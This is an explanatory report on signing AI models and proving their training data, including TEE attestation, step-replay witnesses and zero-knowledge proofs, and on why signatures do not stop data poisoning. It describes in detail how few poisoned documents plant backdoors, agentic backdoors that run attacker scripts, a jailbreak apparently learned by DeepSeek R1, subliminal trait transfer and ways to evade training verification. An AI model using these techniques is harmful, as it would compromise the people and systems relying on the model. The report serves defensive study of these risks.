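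Timestamps limit the damage when a key has to be revoked. Suppose an intruder copies the company's key on 10 June and the company finds out on 20 June, after signing 40 genuine models with it over the past year. If each signature has a timestamp from an independent service, the bank can keep accepting signatures made before 10 June and reject the rest. The intruder cannot backdate a forgery, because the service supplies the time. Without timestamps, the bank cannot tell genuine signatures from forged ones, and the company has to re-sign all 40 models with a new key. If the date of the theft is uncertain, the company should use the earliest plausible one.

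Sigstore has no long-lived key to revoke, but a thief who has the developer's login can get a new certificate whenever the last one expires. Forged signatures will still pass the check after the company recovers the account, so the company has to give customers a list of digests to reject. Customers then need a program that checks each model against the list before every load. The company can also add its own genuine releases to the list if it later finds a serious flaw in them.

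### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls itself the first major hub to offer this. It uses its own signature even on other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. A user can therefore confirm that NVIDIA published that copy of Llama, but not that it matches what Meta released.

Signing is at an earlier stage elsewhere. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF lists Kaggle and NGC as hubs that have integrated the format, but in the same article it describes the work at Kaggle as a prototype.

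Hugging Face is far larger, with more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Developers can sign their uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models used this option. Those studies predate OMS, so the current share is uncertain, but it is probably still low given the 2026 finding that developers on open hubs rarely sign whole releases.

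Even signed models often go unchecked. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that developers had begun to sign models but users still had to set up checks on downloads by hand. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers. The add-on, which Red Hat includes in a product, checks files already on a server's disk, and only for programs an administrator has selected. Kliukovkin's proposal to build signature checks into KServe's downloader was still under review.

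Experience with ordinary software suggests that optional signing will not spread far. Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, requires signatures, but the Python Package Index made them optional and few developers used them. Users could not verify many of the signatures, and the index eventually dropped the feature. Hubs could quickly increase the number of signed models by signing every upload automatically, as Kaggle tried, but those signatures would not cover anything that happened to a model before it was uploaded.

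## Proving which data a model was trained on

Suppose the company signs both its training dataset and its model, and the bank finds both signatures valid. The bank then knows that neither has changed since the company signed it, but not that the company trained the model on that dataset. The company could have added 250 other documents during training, used an older version of the data by mistake, or bought the model from someone else. Both signatures would still be valid, because each covers only its own files.

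Nobody knows how to recover a full list of training records from a model's weights, because every record changes the same billions of numbers. Repeating the whole training run to check a claimed list would cost about as much as the original. The evidence therefore has to come from the developer, its hardware or a record made during training, and anyone relying on that evidence, such as a bank, needs a reason to believe it.

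### The developer's signed statement

The easiest evidence to produce is an attestation in which the company names the data it used. In 2023 Google proposed that model developers adopt the records that SLSA, a framework for secure software builds, uses for ordinary programs. Like an OpenSSF model signature, a SLSA record is an in-toto statement. It identifies the product, the process that made it, the inputs and the system that ran the process.

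Suppose the company fine-tunes version 5 of its code-writing model on a dataset of secure functions. This is a simplified record with made-up digests:

```
subject
  code-model-v5-secure         52e0…9b
predicateType
  SLSA provenance, version 1
buildDefinition
  buildType                    fine-tuning
  externalParameters           3 passes, learning rate 0.00005
  resolvedDependencies
    code-model-v5              7d10…e2
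    secure-functions, v2       a83f…11   (Merkle root)
    training program           e604…d7
runDetails
  builder                      the company's training service
```

The bank compares the first digest with that of the model it downloaded, the base model's digest with the manifest for version 5, and the Merkle root with the one the curators signed. If an intruder changed the dataset on the company's disks after the curators signed it, the root in the record will differ from the signed one, provided the training service hashed the data it actually loaded. The two separate signatures would not have revealed this change.

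The bank has to trust the training service to record the right root, because an administrator who controls the service can enter any root. *package v1*, the documentation for an in-toto software library, defines the builder as everything that people have to trust to run the build and record it faithfully.

An honest record can also be incomplete. ralphbean's question to the SLSA project, *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM?*, quotes version 1.2 of the specification, under which the list of inputs need only be complete on a "best effort" basis, even at the third build level. If a script downloads a second script, which then downloads a data file, the record should list both downloads, but it may not. The record is therefore better evidence that the company used the listed data than that it used nothing else, and the omitted inputs may include an attacker's documents.

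C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* also covers how to record a model's training data, using a signed format first used for photographs. It accompanies version 2.3 of the standard, dated 5 January (C2PA, 2026). A model's manifest lists the model's "ingredients", each with an address and a hash. The fine-tuned model above would have two, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each can have its own manifest, so the bank can follow the links back to earlier models and their data.

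An adapter has the same two ingredients. When an adapter runs with its base model, a developer can describe the adapter as the model that produced the output, with the base model as an ingredient, or list the two as separate models working together. The second description is clearer to someone who doesn't know that an adapter cannot run alone, but it repeats information. C2PA also has no guidance yet on representing groups of models.

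C2PA also suggests a manifest for each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The manifest lists the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. If the company later finds that poisoned data entered the run in March, it can identify the last checkpoint saved before then. The guidance recommends separate credentials for the training and testing parts of a dataset, and warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data are divided or the order in which the model sees them.

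One sample manifest in the guidance lists SHA-1 as the hash function for a model file. SHA-256, which most of the samples use, is the better choice because since 2017 researchers have been able to produce two different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

A signed statement takes little work beyond hashing the files, and developers can make one for even the largest models. The published examples are small, however. Sigstore calls its SLSA records for models a proof of concept, and its examples train on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

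A record like this is useful to a bank that trusts the company but worries about intruders, particularly if the training service is separate from the systems that store the data. CoSAI points out that an attacker who wants to stay hidden must then compromise several systems, such as the one that makes the model and the one that issues signing certificates. If the bank suspects the company itself, it needs evidence that does not depend on the company's own statements.

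### Statements made by hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can supply a record that the machine's administrators cannot easily change. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel Labs system that uses TEEs at every stage from preparing data to running the finished model. The system is intended for a company that rents computers from a provider who might poison the data or skip part of the training to save money.

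A fine-tuning run would go roughly as follows:

1. A recording program hashes the dataset, the base model and the other inputs. A verification service compares them with the expected hashes and checks the records from earlier stages.
2. The training software runs inside the TEE, which measures the software and keeps other programs on the machine from interfering with it.
3. The recording program hashes the new weights. It writes a record with the hashes of the inputs and outputs and the TEE's measurements, and signs it with a key generated inside the TEE.
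4. The signed record also contains the hash of the record for each input, such as the one made when the company cleaned the dataset. This links the stages into a chain.
5. The program sends the record to a transparency log, which in the prototype is a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor.

The bank's verifier checks the signatures and hashes, then checks the hardware evidence, and then follows the chain back as far as the bank's policy requires. If someone skipped the cleaning stage, the chain will lack the expected record.

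Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype while fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The reranker job used two base models of about two billion weights each. Recording added less than 8% to training time in every test, mainly because it had to generate manifests. Saving the results of earlier checks and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

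They describe these measurements as preliminary and give only upper limits. They argue that the design would stop various attacks but do not report trying any. The results are reasonable evidence that the records are practical for small fine-tuning jobs, but weak evidence that the design is secure.

The Atlas prototype used Intel TDX, which protects the main processor, but most large models train on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge this gap in GPU attestation. Confidential GPUs, which Asad and Grunseid tested, have narrowed the gap, but their training runs did not produce Atlas's records, so the overhead of using both together is unknown.

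Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and it excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Its evidence is therefore more reliable against tampering by a remote administrator than against tampering by the company that houses the servers.

Someone the bank trusts also has to read the measured training program and confirm that it has no undeclared source of data, because it could download extra documents or have them hidden in its code. Spoczynski and colleagues say that the log makes it possible to detect undeclared inputs, but this works only for inputs that the recording program observes.

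### Recording each step and replaying a few

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) proposed a way to check a model's training without special hardware. The method is meant to let readers of scientific papers confirm, for example, that a model had not trained on its test questions.

Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the program uses a batch of data to calculate adjustments to the weights, applies them, and updates the optimiser state, which typically includes running averages of past adjustments. Anyone with the same starting point, data and program can repeat the step and compare the results. The system records every step but repeats only a small random share.

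The first record fixes the starting weights and optimiser state, a hash of the training program, and a fresh random value that distinguishes this run from any other. For each step, a separate attesting program then does the following:

1. It records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before the step.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
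3. It calculates a random number from these entries. In the tests, the number called for a replay 1% of the time.
4. For a replay, it repeats the step with the declared data and program. It compares the optimiser state in full, the fingerprint of the weights, and one weight chosen at random.

The trainer has to commit to each step before learning whether it will be replayed, and so cannot cheat only on the steps that aren't checked. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, and the attesting program signs each record with a new key, so changing an old record would break the chain.

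#### The weight sketch

The fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, has to be quick to compute because the program makes one at every step. The program multiplies each row of weights by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the results and hashes the totals.

Suppose a row has three weights, and the sketch multiplies them by 0.6, 0.48 and 0.64 and adds the results. Changing any one weight changes the total, so a cheat must alter at least two to hide a change, for example by raising the first by 0.04 and lowering the second by 0.05, since 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.48 × 0.05. The real sketch keeps many totals for each row. With 40 totals, a hidden change to a row must alter at least 41 weights. Altering more weights makes it more likely that the weight chosen at random during a replay will be one of them.

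#### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose the company falsifies k steps by training on data that differ from the declared batch. If the program replays each step with probability p, and every replay of a false step exposes it, then

probability that all k escape = (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01, the company would get away with 500 false steps less than 1% of the time, 100 false steps 37% of the time, and five false steps 95% of the time.

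Even a small number of poisoned documents matters, because a backdoor may need only 250. If the company puts one in each of 250 steps, it has an 8% chance of escaping detection. If it packs all of them into five large batches, the chance is 95%. Liu and Sharma report nearly certain detection at the levels of poisoning that earlier research had found effective, but they spread the false data evenly over the run, so their result does not cover a company that concentrates it. Concentrating the poison is also risky for the attacker, because a backdoor learned in five steps might fade during later training. Replaying half the steps would reduce the chance of all five escaping detection to 3%, but would mean doing half the training twice.

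The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is weaker than the simple formula. Leaving out a negligible term for someone breaking the cryptography, it is

probability that all k escape ≤ (1 − p × g/N)ᵏ,

where N is the number of weights in the model and g is the smallest number of weights that a change can alter without affecting the sketch. For a model with two billion weights, p = 0.01 and an illustrative g of 41, the bound after a million false steps is still about 99.98%. In such a case the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

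The bound is so loose because it allows for a cheat who alters only a few dozen weights per step, hides the change from the sketch and leaves the optimiser state correct. If the optimiser state is wrong, any replay exposes the step, and the simple formula applies. Ordinary training on undeclared data changes most of the weights and usually the optimiser state too, so the simple formula is a fair estimate for a careless cheat, but it is not guaranteed to hold for a careful one.

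Liu and Sharma also tried to defeat the sketch. They adjusted a model with 100 million weights to behave differently on chosen text while keeping its sketch as close as possible to the original sketch. The sketch exposed every altered model they report. This is encouraging, though it covers only one method of attack on a small model.

A dishonest trainer might also repeat the whole run until the verifier happened to replay none of the false steps. The formal design prevents this by having the verifier register each attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that the trainer would need about 100 full training runs on average, which would be too expensive. That figure is right only if the trainer falsifies about 460 steps. A trainer who falsified five would usually escape detection on the first run, so registering attempts is essential.

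#### Trusting the attesting program

The formulas depend on the attesting program running correctly, but it runs on the trainer's own computer. In their proof, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographically secure way to confirm what the program did, such as a zkVM, which produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. To save time, the version they built instead uses white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys in deliberately obscure code. They assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, extract its code, or change it without detection.

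This is a strong assumption about someone who has full control of the computer and plenty of time. The paper cites a white-box version of the AES cipher from 2002, and cryptographers had found a practical way to extract its key by 2004. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed. They say this was not a professional audit. For now, the bank would be relying on obfuscation that few people have tried to break. Running the attesting program in a TEE would be an obvious improvement, although the bank would then depend on the hardware too.

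The starting weights are another gap. The verifier receives them, and Liu and Sharma assume that inspection would reveal anything important hidden in them. That is reasonable if training begins from random numbers that the verifier can regenerate from a published seed. But if the company fine-tunes a base model, that model could already contain a backdoor, and inspecting billions of weights is unlikely to reveal it. The bank would therefore need similar evidence for the base model.

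The training program could also contain hidden data. Liu and Sharma therefore extract the program in a self-contained form and measure its size, since a large dataset would make it conspicuously big. A size limit is less effective against a few hundred short documents.

#### Asking about a particular text

The record also lets people check whether the declared data included a particular text. The attesting program hashes every run of, say, 50 consecutive tokens. Someone who suspects the company trained on a document can hash its text the same way and look for matches. The public website that Liu and Sharma built for these records stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can report a false match but never misses a real one. A reworded copy produces different hashes, so finding no match rules out only the exact wording.

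Liu and Sharma distinguish two kinds of deception. In an inclusion attack, the trainer uses undeclared data, such as test questions. In an exclusion attack, the trainer falsely claims to have left a sample out. The system is meant to defend against both when the verifier can see the training data. When only the weights are public, it covers only inclusion attacks.

#### Scale and cost

The tests covered language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. On two H100 GPUs, with 1% of steps replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier can check the records on a single processor core as they arrive, without repeating any training.

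Liu and Sharma measured these costs over 100 million tokens, but a two-billion-weight model normally trains on tens of billions or more. The experiments on catching false steps used the smallest model. These results show that the method is affordable for academic work, but the largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger and train across thousands of GPUs.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In principle, the company could prove that a certain program, run on data with a certain Merkle root, produced weights with a certain digest, while keeping the data and the weights secret. The bank would not need to trust the company, its hardware or an obscured program.

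The difficulty is that these proofs take a lot of computing. Liu and Sharma cite zkDL, a 2025 system that takes just under a second to prove one training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model, each step would take about 200 seconds for a model with two billion weights, and proving a run of 100,000 steps would take more than seven months. Researchers are working on faster designs, including a 2026 proposal for frontier models that relies on dedicated hardware, but Liu and Sharma describe that proposal as a formal sketch.

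Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to avoid this cost by not proving the training steps at all. In their example, a hospital wants a medical model's users to know that it learned from approved patient records, without showing anyone the records. The hospital puts the records into a hash tree and signs the root together with a description of the dataset. The model's provider receives the data, fine-tunes a base model, and calculates how much each layer's weights have changed:

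ΔW = W − W₀,

where W₀ is the base model's weights and W is the new ones. The provider then derives a list of random-looking numbers, v, from secret values used to conceal the hospital's signature and description. It multiplies each weight change by the matching number in v and adds up the results to get a binding value, B.

When a user asks a question, the provider returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the hospital signed the dataset's description, that the provider calculated ΔW and B correctly, and that a hash ties the description to this question and answer. The user learns neither the records nor the weights.

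None of these facts shows that the hospital's data produced the weights. Suppose a tiny model has base weights (1, 2), and v is (3, 4). Training on the hospital's records might give (1.5, 2.5), so the changes are (0.5, 0.5) and B is 3.5. Training on poisoned records might instead give (0.7, 2.9), with changes of (−0.3, 0.9) and a B of 2.7. Both calculations are correct, and the user cannot tell which value B should have. A dishonest provider could train on the poisoned records, attach the hospital's signed description, and produce a valid proof.

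Namazi and colleagues claim that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the approved data, but their security definition counts a proof as a forgery only if it uses a dataset description that the hospital never signed. The proof also does not show that the committed model produced the answer. They suggest adding separate proofs of training and of the model's output, which would address both problems but require much of the computation that ZKPROV avoids.

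Namazi and colleagues assume that the hospital is honest and signs only genuine datasets. If it signs a dataset containing false diagnoses, ZKPROV gives the user no warning.

Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 biomedical questions. They report that a MacBook Air produced a proof covering 32 layers in 1.45 seconds, but they give the proof time as 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems. They also report the same times for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, down to a hundredth of a millisecond, so at least one set of results is probably a copying error. Verification took 1 to 1.5 seconds. These figures make the speed hard to judge, and the proof would not be evidence of training even at the fastest reported speed.

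Companies can also use zero-knowledge proofs in audits, for example to prove a model's accuracy on an auditor's questions without revealing the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that the provider must commit to both the model and its training data before anyone chooses the audit data, and that the audit data must be independent of both. Otherwise, a provider who knows the questions can prepare training data that make the model pass, and the proof will be valid even though the result is misleading. In Liu and Sharma's replay, the steps to check are likewise chosen only after the trainer has committed to them.

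### What each method asks the bank to trust

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom or what the bank must trust | Cost | Largest reported test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA or C2PA record | The developer states that it used the listed data | The developer and its training service | Hashing and a signature | SLSA examples trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Atlas | Measured software took in the listed files and produced the model | The hardware, the log, the verification service and whoever inspected the software | Under 8% more training time | Fine-tuning with base models of about 2 billion weights |
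| Training Witnesses | The recorded steps probably match the declared data and program | The attesting program and the starting weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion weights |
| ZKPROV | The provider holds a signed dataset description and committed to a change in weights | The authority that signed the data, and the provider's word that it trained on them | 1.45 or 122 seconds per proof | 8 billion weights, 800 training examples |
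| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The declared program and data produced the model | The proof system | Just under a second per step | 10 million weights, for zkDL |

A signed record is the sensible minimum, since any developer can produce one now. For a large commercial model, hardware evidence is the most practical addition, provided the machines are in a data centre the developer does not control. Training Witnesses suits open research models, where the verifier can see the data and a false result does less harm than in a bank. ZKPROV in its present form should not count as evidence of which data a model was trained on.

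Even a perfect version of any of these methods would only show the bank which data the model was trained on. If the company's curators had signed a dataset without noticing 250 poisoned documents in it, every check would still pass.

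## What a valid signature does not say about the data

The argument that signed provenance prevents poisoning has three premises:

1. The data are the same bytes that someone signed.
2. The signer is who they claim to be.
3. The data were harmless when that person signed them.

If all three premises hold, it seems to follow that the developer trains on harmless data. Hashes and signatures support the premise about unchanged bytes, and certificates and logs support the premise about identity. Cryptography does not support the premise about harmlessness, because a program hashes a poisoned document the same way it hashes a clean one.

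Stokes and colleagues claim that VAMP assures a system's integrity, which is true only if integrity means that nobody has altered anything since the signing. But they also write that authentication "ensures the trustworthiness of the final prediction results", which would also require the data to be harmless. In their conclusion they claim, more carefully, that a developer can verify that nobody has altered the training and validation sets, and the cryptography supports that.

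### Poison that arrives before signing

The DeepSeek R1 case is the best-known example of an outsider getting text into a commercial model. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) gives the first-hand account. Pliny kept a public code repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's guardrails, for more than 25 models. In January 2025 users found that R1 dropped its usual refusals when they asked it to look up what Pliny had written about "liberating" models and then liberate itself. This worked even without an internet connection, and Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training. The timing fitted a July 2024 prediction that planted text would take about six months to show up, because developers retrain their models only at intervals.

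This is an inference from how the model behaved. Figueroa and Pliny did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and they report no control test, such as making the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. R1 could have learned the jailbreaks from articles and posts about Pliny, or it might have complied with any request in that style. Figueroa and Pliny's explanation is plausible, but Banerjee and Aarne present it as more certain than it is.

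A similar trick at about the same time used web search instead of training. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny got round the guardrails of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with an 11-word prompt that made the model search the web, where it found instructions Pliny had posted months earlier.

If R1 did learn from the repository, signing would not have prevented this, because Pliny's signature on the repository and DeepSeek's signature on its crawl would both have been valid and come from genuine signers.

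### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of their training data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. At that rate, an attacker would have to write 260 million poisoned tokens for a dataset of 260 billion, and a curator might well notice them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more data, at about 20 tokens per weight, and some of the smaller ones also got half or double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each had a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to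 teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest dataset.

A curator is very unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents in a dataset of a billion by spot checks. A random sample of 10,000 has a 0.25% chance of containing even one. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the curator would have to read about 12 million documents and recognise the poison on sight.

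Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

In another experiment, the researchers taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued training it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

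Two studies from 2026 did check this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that carry out commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes. They described downloading and running a script from the attacker's website as the routine response to a certain trigger. All later training was clean. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to get into the model's input. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target company's computers.

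In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of poison, with no trigger. They tried to make models favour one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault.

| Source | Largest model | Poison | Effect before later training | Effect after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger | Not tested |
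| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents (0.1% of tokens) | Low, as the model had not yet learned the command format | Malicious command on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 2,500 documents (0.0005%) | Low | Malicious command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Preference for the favoured name up 19 points | Up 2.6 points |

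Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. The 1.4% figure comes from one training run. Even so, the poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and clean models never did. The backdoor worked better in larger models.

The poison in Graf and colleagues' study probably faded because ordinary chat training changes how a model compares products but rarely changes a rule about one unusual trigger. The studies show that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but planting a harmful action that reliably survives later training has so far taken many more. Hu and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of data, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

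### Dishonest and deceived signers

A dishonest publisher can sign harmful work under its real name. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person made backdoored coding models, each on a single GPU in 14 minutes to a few hours. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models put malicious code in every output. Anyone who made such a model could publish it with a valid signature and a complete, accurate list of its training data. A buyer who checked only the signature would know who published the model but not that it had a backdoor.

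An honest signer can be deceived. If a newspaper signs every page its website sends out, its signature covers both the article its reporters wrote and the comments strangers wrote underneath.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would reach a training set. They looked for comment sections in about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They then replaced real comments in the stored copies with their own and ran the pages through the filters that the developers of an open model had used. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters:

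0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker would therefore have to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset, which automated posting makes feasible. The true number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate leaves out spam defences not visible in a stored page. Their comments also averaged under 40 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

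### Pages with no signed original

Few authors sign their web pages. A crawler usually fetches a page over TLS, which confirms that the reply came from the website's server. But the crawler cannot prove this to anyone else, because both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that authenticate the text, so the crawler could have forged the reply. Users of the dataset therefore have to trust the curators' claim that the crawler received this text from this address.

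The address is also weak evidence of who wrote the text. If an attacker buys an expired domain before the curators first crawl it, the curators have no earlier version to compare with. Someone may have vandalised a Wikipedia article just before the site copied it. In these cases the signature identifies the curator but not whoever wrote the text, who is more likely to have poisoned it.

### Authentic data that mislead

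Data can cause harm even without an attack. Labels, for example, are often wrong. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, were errors. If ImageNet's curators had signed that set, the signature would have been valid despite the errors, and it would have made any later change to the labels detectable, including corrections.

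Accurate data can also be unrepresentative. The Melbourne recordings that Dahme used showed mostly cars and very few trucks. That may reflect the traffic at those junctions, but it makes the recordings a poor basis for a system that has to recognise trucks.

Duplicates distort a dataset by giving some text extra weight. Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large web dataset. If each hash covers only a record's content, exact copies have the same hash and can be found that way, but near-copies cannot.

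Data also go out of date. If the company's curators signed a collection of secure code in 2022 and someone found a flaw in one of its methods in 2025, the signature is still valid and the company's model still recommends the method. Old data can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. The names were genuine and the source was well documented, but the model began to answer as if it were the 19th century.

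How much damage small errors do is still uncertain. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training data and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts clean text. They found roughly

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In most simple theories a is 2, so cutting the bad data to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. The exponents in their own theory are below 2, and in some conditions below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, the same cut would leave about a third of the damage. A curator could then remove most of the errors and still have a noticeably worse model.

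### Backdoors that a buyer cannot find

Even if all three premises are true, the model may still have a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own past cases. But the firm has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, and it sells this service to customers.

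Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the firm can hide such a backdoor in two ways. The simpler one works on any model. The firm adds a component that checks small details of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, for a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Without the firm's private key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the altered model gives a different answer from the original. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot make a new one. However, an expert who studies the model's inner workings might notice the extra component.

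The second way applies to random Fourier features, an older training method in which a program draws many random waves and learns how to combine them. The firm uses the bank's data and the correct algorithm but draws the waves so that they share a hidden pattern. A small shift of the input in a secret direction then reverses the waves, which reverses the model's answer. Even with all the weights and training data, the bank cannot tell this model from one trained honestly unless it can solve a lattice problem of the kind used in cryptography.

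In this case the data are harmless, the signatures are valid, and a record of the training inputs would be accurate. The attack is in the random numbers. To rule it out, the bank would have to supply these numbers itself, get proof that the firm drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. It would also need proof that the firm followed the algorithm, which is much harder to get if the firm is hired to design the training as well as run it. Extra training by the bank may not remove the signature-based backdoor.

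The proof for the second method covers simple networks, such as those with one hidden layer, but not today's language models. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, it still shows that no general test can find every backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot hide a backdoor this well. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model a secret trigger rule. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training program and learn the rule too. If a rule is too complicated for the defender to learn this way, the model cannot learn it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this result.

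The defender still has to get those examples, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, and the proof does not help find the first one. The proof also does not cover attackers who choose the weights, the random numbers, or specially optimised training inputs. But it suggests that whoever trained the model is a greater threat to the bank than a stranger who posted text online, and a signature at least identifies the trainer.

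### Harmless-looking data from another model

Many developers train one model on text that another has written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that the text does not mention, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, wolves, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
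2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports a test in which the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although a curator could read every list in the training data and find nothing to object to. The paper warns that this could happen by accident or that an attacker could use it to poison data.

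Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief and colleagues report that the wolf figure fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard instruction that the student had seen before every training example. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small adapter (a LoRA). However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without adapters, and between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. Those experiments used models not yet trained as assistants, and in some of them the student saw the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the text alone. This may partly explain why the results differ.

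*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can also pass from a teacher model to a student model. A teacher trained to count letters in words wrote answers to general instructions, and a student trained on those answers reached up to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. A control student trained on the ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When the student came from a different model family, nothing transferred.

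A provenance record should therefore name the model that wrote the data, ideally by its digest, so that a developer can avoid training on text from a suspect model related to its own. The record also has to include the instructions that the model received, because the digest of its weights doesn't cover them. In the wolf experiment, the teacher differed from an ordinary copy only in its instructions, so the weights of both had the same digest.

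Clarke and colleagues also found that a dataset that is harmless alone can become harmful when combined with other data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

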